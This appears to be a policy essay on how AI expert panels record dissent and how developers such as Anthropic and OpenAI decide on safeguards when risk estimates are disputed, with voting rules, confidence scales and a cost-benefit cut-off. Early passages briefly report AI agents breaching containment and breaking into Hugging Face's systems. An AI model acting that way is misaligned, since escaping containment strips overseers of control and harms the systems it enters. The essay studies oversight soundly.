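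The two causal explanations can both be true, but they call for different remedies. If poor security was the main problem, companies need better-isolated test environments, but if training was, better isolation only postpones the trouble until an agent finds a way out. The press release doesn't state how many of the 40 members give most weight to each explanation. It also includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is much more sweeping than the rest, and it would help readers to know how many members would endorse it.

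Some members gave their own views at an event the same day. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Barral, the Google DeepMind executive, said "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa, who does not work for an AI company, also criticised how people talk about existential risk, so Barral's employer may not explain her view. Bengio distinguished between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. An official text could make the same distinction for each claim.

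### Votes on the EU panel

The EU panel has the most formal power of the three. Its 60 members took office in June 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires at least four-fifths of them to be nationals of EU member states or of three associated countries. The European Commission also aims to include at least one expert from each of these countries, if a qualified person applies, and no more than three from any one country.

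Under the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then request information, evaluate the model or demand changes, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, though this requires a different level of support than an alert does.

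| Step | Support needed | With 60 members |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a request for information | A third of members | 20 |
| Send a qualified alert | A simple majority of members | 31 |

These thresholds give a substantial minority a way to act on its concerns. If 24 members are worried about a model and 36 are not, the 24 can't send an alert, but they can ask for information that might persuade the others. It makes sense to require less agreement to request information than to issue a warning that could damage a company.

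The AI Office still assesses whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it. If it agrees, only the rapporteur (the member in charge of that task) and the members working on the task can see what the company sends. Other members may therefore have to vote on an alert without seeing the most important evidence. The rapporteur could reduce this problem by giving them a summary that both supporters and opponents of the alert have approved.

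Members also need to agree on what they are voting on. Suppose all 60 think there is a 20% chance that a model poses a serious risk. They might all vote no if asked whether the model is dangerous, but yes if asked whether they have reason to suspect that it is. The Act uses the second wording, but each member still has to judge how much suspicion is enough.

The majority rule doesn't by itself record dissent. An alert that passes by 31 votes to 29 looks the same as a unanimous one unless the panel publishes the count and the minority's reasons. The European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) lets the panel vote by "silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This is convenient for routine decisions, but if the panel used it for an alert, nobody could tell which members had agreed and which hadn't read the proposal. Anthropic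 made a similar mistake when it counted a missing survey answer as a no.

The panel is more independent of companies than of the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide its secretariat, which must agree to the rules of procedure and helps the chair choose who works on each task. If the panel wanted to report that the AI Office was enforcing the law too weakly, it would depend on that office's staff to organise the work.

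The panel's first documented contribution was to enforcement. After a special meeting on 9 October, members supplied questions for the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to answer questions about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Members who disagree about the cause of an incident can still agree on what to ask about it, and agreeing on questions may be the most useful thing a divided panel can do quickly.

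### One scientist on three panels

Bengio chaired the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU panel. Each appointment makes sense because he is one of the most cited researchers in the field, but his role in all three bodies makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it seems. A policymaker who finds the same conclusion in two of their reports may think that two groups reached it independently, even though Bengio was involved in both.

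Kahl asks whether anyone checks how such roles interact. In 2025, the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to support the Safety Report. It awarded the contract without competition because he chaired the report. Officials assessed possible conflicts of interest, but when a member of the House of Lords asked whether they would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed.

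Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund awarded up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government said that the board has no role in choosing projects and that the money goes to the organisation, not to Bengio. It was also asked which interests board members had declared, but didn't answer. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio.

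Others besides the chair have overlapping roles. Malcolm Murray, who led the SaferAI work on cyber risk described earlier, also led a chapter of the 2026 Safety Report. The field is too small to staff several panels without such overlap, and excluding everyone who has done relevant research would leave panels that know very little. Panels could publish each member's other roles next to the sections that member worked on, and have someone with no stake in a method write the passage that assesses it.

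### How climate scientists grade their confidence

The IPCC has used standard terms for uncertainty for many years. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. No formula determines this level, but it should rise as evidence and agreement improve.

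The UN panel's claims about the Hugging Face attack could be graded in the same way. The ratings in this table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Robust | High | Very high |
| Current training can give agents goals that nobody intended | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Humans will lose control of AI agents within ten years | Limited | Low | Very low |

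In the last row, "very low confidence" means that the basis for the claim is weak, not that the event is unlikely. The IPCC has a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "unlikely" at most 33%. Authors normally use this scale only when they have high confidence in the finding. In experiments, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people interpret these terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, and that printing the numbers beside the words reduces the problem.

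The IPCC's projections of sea-level rise show how a panel can obscure the worst case by reporting only what it can estimate well. In 2007, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the panel thought the research was too limited to support an estimate. The report disclosed the omission, but a reader who looked only at the range could take 59 centimetres for the worst case. The 2021 report handled the problem better by giving a likely range and adding, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions.

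The most important outcomes that AI panels assess often have the least evidence. Panels that write only what every member can support tend to leave these outcomes out, but including them without noting how weak the evidence is makes them look as well supported as everything else.

Using the IPCC's terms would still leave some problems. Readers who see a rating of "low agreement" learn that there is a dispute, but not who disagrees or why. Authors choose the rating, so a chair who wants a confident report could set it too high. AI findings go out of date faster than climate findings, so a panel would need to attach a date and a list of models to each rating.

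### A duty to explain disagreements

The 2002 EU regulation that created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires it to watch for differences between its scientific opinions and those of other bodies doing similar work. When it finds one, it must contact the other body and make sure both have the same information. If a substantial difference remains and the other body is an EU agency, a scientific committee of the Commission or a national authority, the two must either resolve it or write a joint public document that explains the disputed scientific issues and identifies the uncertainties in the data.

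EFSA and two other bodies disagreed in 2023 over bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings. EFSA had cut its estimate of the safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of a study in which the chemical increased the number of certain immune cells in mice. The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment doubted that this increase was a good enough sign of harm to people. The German institute calculated a safe intake 1,000 times higher than EFSA's.

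The agencies still disagreed, but their joint documents showed that the main dispute was over whether a measurable effect in mice could stand in for a disease in humans. AI evaluators have the same kind of dispute when they ask whether success on a proxy task shows that a model is dangerous. In December 2024, despite the agencies' disagreement, the European Commission banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food.

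A similar duty would be useful for AI. Suppose the EU panel warned that a model gives novices real help with biological weapons, while a national AI institute concluded that it doesn't. The two might have used different comparison groups, or one might have counted completed laboratory steps and the other only finished procedures. The duty would require them to explain such differences in writing, and a company could no longer simply quote whichever body it preferred. The two bodies could do this in a few weeks because they wouldn't need new experiments.

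EU law can impose such a duty only on bodies under its jurisdiction. The UN panel and the Safety Report would have to accept it voluntarily. The duty also works only when two institutions have each published a position. If the disagreement is within one panel, that panel has to disclose it.

### Consensus or recorded dissent

There are good reasons to want a panel to agree. Members who have to agree on a text must listen to one another, which can expose misunderstandings that would survive if each submitted a separate opinion. A minister with an hour to read a report needs to know what most experts think. And if sceptics and worried researchers, who usually disagree, both accept that a test is unreliable, a reader has more reason to believe it than if only one side does.

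Panel members may agree on vague wording because they can't agree on anything precise. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% can both accept "AI may pose serious risks." The sentence is too vague to record their disagreement. Panels could check for this by asking members privately, before publication, what probability they think each key sentence expresses. If the answers differ widely, the members have agreed only on the wording.

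Recording dissent preserves information that a decision-maker may need. Suppose 37 members of a panel put the chance that a model gives novices real help at 2%, and three put it at 25%. The median is 2%, but the mean is about 3.7%. A government that would require safeguards above 3% would want to know about those three members and whether their reasons are sound. A written record also lets people check later who was right, which would help them choose the next panel.

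The strongest argument against publishing dissent is that others will exploit it. The tobacco industry did this for decades. Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", and companies in other industries later used the same methods against climate change research. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation could quote two dissenting members of a panel of 40 as proof that the science is unsettled. A campaign group could likewise quote two members who expect a catastrophe next year.

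Readers can misjudge how divided a panel is even when its report gives the size of the minority. In a study published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had divided on various questions. Those who also read one comment from each side were worse than those who saw only the numbers at distinguishing questions on which the economists nearly all agreed from those on which they were split. A panel that gives two dissenters as much space as their 38 colleagues could mislead readers in the same way.

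Hiding dissent doesn't protect a panel for long. Members talk to journalists, resign or publish their own papers, and a disagreement that comes out later looks as if the panel concealed it. Critics of the UN panel have already attacked it for playing down disagreements. If a panel publishes a dissent itself, it can at least state how many members hold it and print a reply.

A panel can also make dissent harder to misuse by requiring it to be specific. Here is an invented example, based on the laboratory trial with 153 novices:

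> Three of 40 members put the chance that current models give novices real help at 25%, compared with a median of 2%. They rely on the trial's combined analysis, which suggested that models probably help. They would lower their estimate to below 5% if a trial ten times as large found no difference. The other members reply that the researchers had not planned the combined analysis in advance.

This dissent would be difficult to present as a general rejection of the panel's report because it concerns one claim, gives a number and identifies the evidence that would end the dispute. Dissenters should also sign their statements and list their interests, so that readers know if a dissenter works for a company that would benefit. Some members might face retaliation from their employers or governments if they signed. In those cases the chair could confirm the person's interests and publish the statement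 without a name.

A scientific minority statement is most useful for disagreements over factual, causal and forecasting claims that could change a decision. Members who dislike a report's tone can tell its editors, and disputes about how much risk is acceptable don't belong in the statement.

The UN panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel should adopt rules on dissent before its members start drafting. Nobody will know yet who will end up in the minority, so members will have reason to choose rules they would accept on either side.

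## Deciding while the estimate is disputed

Developers usually have to decide how to release a model before anyone can settle a dispute about its dangers. Reviewers and panels can narrow or record the dispute, but developers still have to act on the remaining uncertainty. Their decision then depends largely on which side has to provide evidence and what that evidence has to show.

### Who has to prove what

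A developer can add safeguards only if tests show that a model is dangerous, or add them unless tests show that it isn't. These two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is weak, a developer following the first rule releases the model without added safeguards, while one following the second adds them.

The second rule also gives developers a reason to test well. Suppose a company must add safeguards unless it can rule out an uplift of 10 percentage points on a proxy task. In a small trial with 50 novices in each group, 10 succeed without the model and 11 succeed with it. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from −14 to 18 points, so the company has to add the safeguards. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −2 to 6 points, and the company could do without them. If the company had to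 act only on proof of danger, it would not have this reason to pay for the larger trial.

Anthropic wrote a version of the second rule into its safety policy, which defined a series of AI Safety Levels with increasingly strong protections. In 2025, the policy required Anthropic to raise the level if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so a rule like this needs a standard for how far below is enough, and this wording leaves the company to set it.

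### Four precautionary decisions

Anthropic first released a model under Level 3 protections in May 2025, when it did not know whether that model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the relevant threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic noted that it takes longer to determine whether models have reached the threshold as they get closer to it.

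Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with the stronger protections and kept testing. Separate language models screened requests and answers, and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company offered rewards to people who found ways around the screening, and vetted users could get exemptions from it. Anthropic tightened security to make the model harder to steal. It said it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic had decided to prepare the protections soon after releasing Sonnet 3.7, which probably made it easier to act before the evidence was complete.

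OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway and activated the safeguards for that level. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one biology benchmark, compared with 1.5 for the earlier o3, but ten questions are too few to show much. OpenAI also warned that its tests could understate the agent's ability, because better prompting might reveal more, or overstate it, because the agent might look up the answers online.

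NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. A month later, OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. The safeguards may still protect people, but people can no longer tell from the label whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the company's reasoning in more detail. It identifies three skills that were needed for past attacks that caused severe harm: finding advanced software flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI chose a benchmark for each skill and set a "canary" threshold, a score that serves as an early warning. A model has to pass all three thresholds to count as High, but passing doesn't prove that it is High, because the benchmarks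 leave out obstacles such as defenders who might notice an attack. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, passed all three thresholds, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

The margin may have been thin. On the benchmark OpenAI uses for consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%, a difference of about three attempts in 102. Other tests cast doubt on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that it completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Anterola and colleagues list no successes for it in ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. But GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. If OpenAI took the precaution too early, it did so by only about two months.

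According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, although OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence. His wording made a precaution sound like a finding, and anyone who reads it that way will overestimate the evidence.

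### A cut-off for adding safeguards

A simple calculation can replace "sufficiently far below" with a number. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model without safeguards leads to a loss *L*. Safeguards cost *C* and would avert a share *e* of the loss. Without them, the expected loss is *pL*. With them, the total expected cost is *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*. The safeguards are therefore worth having when

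*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

The earlier, simpler formula for inductive risk assumes that safeguards work perfectly and includes their cost only when they turn out to be unnecessary. This one always includes their cost and allows for safeguards that only partly work. If *C* = 2, *e* = 0.5 and *L* = 100, with *C* and *L* in the same unit, the cut-off is 4%.

A dispute about *p* matters to this decision only if the estimates fall on both sides of the cut-off. Experts who say 5% and 60% disagree by a factor of 12, but both should want the safeguards. They might still disagree about a stronger measure. Suppose the company could instead delay the release, at a cost of 20, and avert 90% of the loss. Delay is better than safeguards only when *p* is above 45%, so only the expert who says 60% would delay.

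Suppose two experts give estimates of 1% and 12%. Their mean is 6.5%, above the cut-off, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.6%, just below it. Whether the model gets safeguards therefore depends on the formula used to combine the estimates, as it did with the three biology experts in the earlier example.

### When to buy more evidence

The company could instead pay for a study to find out which of the two experts is right. Suppose it considers them equally likely to be right. Without a study, it should use the mean of 6.5% and add safeguards, for an expected cost of 2 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 5.25. A perfect study would let it skip the safeguards whenever the true figure was 1%, which would lower the expected cost to 4.5. The company should therefore pay no more than the difference, 0.75, for the study. Most studies are worth less because their results can favor the wrong expert.

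| How often the study points to the right expert | Estimate after an alarming result | Estimate after a reassuring result | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 1% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 9.8% | 3.2% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0 |

The study in the last row is worth nothing because even a reassuring result would leave the estimate above 4%, so the company would add the safeguards whatever the study found. A better study is worth buying if it costs less than the amount in the last column, but the company also has to decide what to do while it waits for the result. If the safeguards are easy to remove, it makes sense to keep them in place until then, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

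### Where the calculation breaks down

The least certain number is often *e*. Anterola and colleagues estimate how well access controls would have to work for a model that can carry out a complete network attack. Using illustrative figures, they find that to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, the controls would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under ordinary public access. They stress that nobody has shown that existing safeguards achieve this. If a company assumes that its safeguards avert half the loss when they actually avert only a tenth, its cut-off should be 20% instead of 4%. The safeguards may then not be worth their cost, and the company should consider a stronger measure, such as delay.

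Catastrophic losses cause a different problem. If *L* were 10,000 instead of 100, the cut-off would fall to 0.04%. Experts who put the risk at 0.1% and those who put it at 20% would then both want the safeguards, but people would argue about the size of the loss. No test can distinguish a risk of 0.02% from one of 0.06%, so in practice the rule would require safeguards for almost every model. The rule also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10. That is reasonable for an insurer with many independent risks, but not for a society facing a loss from which it might never recover. A society can reasonably set a limit on such risks that applies whatever the expected benefit.

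The calculation also adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. Suppose the company pays the full cost of the safeguards but would suffer only 5% of the loss, with the rest falling on people who had no say in the decision. If it counted only its own losses, its cut-off would be 2 / (0.5 × 5), or 80%, instead of 4%. Even a company that counts everyone's losses should let a citizens' panel or a legislature set *L* and any overriding limit.

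### An invented case of escalation

To get full credit under the STREAM standard, a model report must summarise any notable disagreements over the results and explain how the developer handled them. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company that has rated a model "Medium Risk" for chemical and biological misuse. The people, votes and institutes' advice in the example are also invented.

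Three of the eight core members of the company's safety team object, each for a different reason. One finds some observations from the trial with novices more worrying than the measured uplift and wants to raise the rating as a precaution. Another doubts that the red team's attacks show what a well-funded attacker could do and wants four to six more weeks of testing. The third thinks the company has underestimated how much the model will improve after release and wants it to plan as if the model will cross the threshold within three months.

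The dispute then goes through several stages:

1. Three outside technical experts consider both positions for three days and vote 2 to 1 to keep the Medium rating. They also call the minority's concerns "technically sound and requiring some redress".
2. The chief safety officer and the chief executive hear both positions. After two days of discussion they keep the rating, but decide to re-evaluate the model sooner, monitor certain kinds of request more closely and consult biosecurity experts.
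3. The company sends both positions and the panel's decision to the British and American government institutes, which jointly recommend a course very similar to the one it adopts.

The example's best feature is that the dissenters lose the vote but still change what the company does. An earlier re-evaluation addresses the third member's worry, and closer monitoring would help if the first member is right. The second member does not get the extra testing requested, and the report should say why. The outside panel's vote on the rating couldn't settle that request, because a panel can agree that a model is Medium on present evidence and still want more evidence. It would be more useful to ask the panel to judge each request separately and to estimate the probability that the model belongs in the higher category. The executives could then compare that probability with a cut-off they had set in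 advance.

A real company would also have to decide who picks the outside experts, since replacing one of them could reverse a 2–1 vote. It should notify the government institutes before deciding, because advice that arrives afterwards is much easier to ignore. The whole procedure could take as little as a week or two, so a tight release schedule is not a good reason to go without one.

### What developers' frameworks provide

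In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how far companies commit to anything similar. They scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. One criterion was whether a company has a "challenge function", people whose job includes questioning management's decisions about risk. No company scored above 50% on it, and seven scored 10% or less. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the table shows scores from a later revision.

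| What the framework provides | OpenAI (%) | Anthropic (%) | Highest of the 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who challenge management's decisions | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| A committee that advises on risk | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Internal audit | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Oversight of risk by the board | 90 | 25 | 90 |
| Safe ways for staff to raise concerns | 25 | 90 | 90 |

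OpenAI has a stronger process for reviewing decisions, and Anthropic gives more protection to staff who report that the company has broken its own rules. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, and the board can reverse management's decision. But OpenAI's leaders can also make decisions without the group, and its framework includes no promise to protect staff from retaliation. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report breaches of its policy and promises to protect them, but it has no standing body to challenge a decision that follows the policy. An employee who thought an estimate was too low would therefore have a committee to persuade at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

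The scores measure published promises, so a company could score badly despite fierce private argument, or score well while ignoring its own framework. They also depend on the researchers' judgment and on an ideal framework that their employer, SaferAI, had helped to develop. Even so, the gaps are hard to blame on the novelty of AI, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. A company that adopted the best governance provision among the twelve for each criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

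### Precaution is costly

A company that acts at a 4% cut-off will often add safeguards that prove unnecessary. If its estimates are accurate, 24 of every 25 models right at the cut-off will not cause the loss. The policy can still be sound, because the safeguards cost little compared with the loss they sometimes prevent. Critics have a point if the company ignores burdens on others, such as when a filter blocks a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions. Anthropic calls the extra computing cost of its screening "moderate" and expects wrongly blocked requests to affect a narrow range of traffic, but both descriptions are too vague to give *C* a value.

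In cybersecurity, safeguards can also reduce protection, because a filter that stops an attacker from finding a software flaw may stop the defender who would have fixed it. OpenAI tries to limit this by giving trusted users more access, and Anthropic's exemptions serve a similar purpose. These measures lower *C* or raise *e*, which strengthens the case for acting on weak evidence.

Attackers can also switch to a competitor's model. If a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, a company's own safeguards prevent much less harm. Stelling and colleagues report that the frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic let the company consider competitors' practices when it judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. This is logical for a single company, because *e* really is smaller. But if every company lowers its safeguards because the others have, the public loses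 protection that all of them could have provided. Common minimum standards would solve this problem better than each company's own judgment.

The objection is strongest against expensive measures. Screening requests for help with biological weapons costs far less than stopping work on a company's most capable model. It therefore makes sense to require little evidence for cheap, easily reversed measures and much more for long delays, unless the possible loss is so large that society has set an overriding limit.

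### Companies judging their own disputes

A developer that decides whether it has ruled out a danger has a stake in the answer. It usually benefits from a low estimate of the danger, which lets it release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. It can also benefit from a high estimate, because calling a model dangerously capable advertises its abilities. Outsiders therefore can't assume that either a reassuring or a precautionary decision was disinterested.

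Outsiders also struggle to check what the company did next. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by a critic who analyses companies' safety claims, objects that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its High security controls in place. The post adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

Developers can also change the rules. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company released Opus 4 under Level 3 protections and said the model did not need Level 4 protections, without having publicly defined Level 4. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even if the revision was sensible, people who relied on the original promise had no say in it. Anthropic's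 next major revision, in 2026, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. California's law does not prevent such changes. Anterola and colleagues note that it penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum standard.

A company can reduce the conflict of interest by giving up some of its choices before testing starts. It can file its cut-off and its formula for combining estimates with a government institute, and let someone else appoint the panel that will hear any dissent. The same restrictions should apply when it wants to remove safeguards. Anthropic reserved the right to lift the protections on Opus 4, and when it came to decide, it would have had customers who found the filters annoying and competitors without them. An outside panel should have to agree that the danger has been ruled out before a company removes the safeguards.
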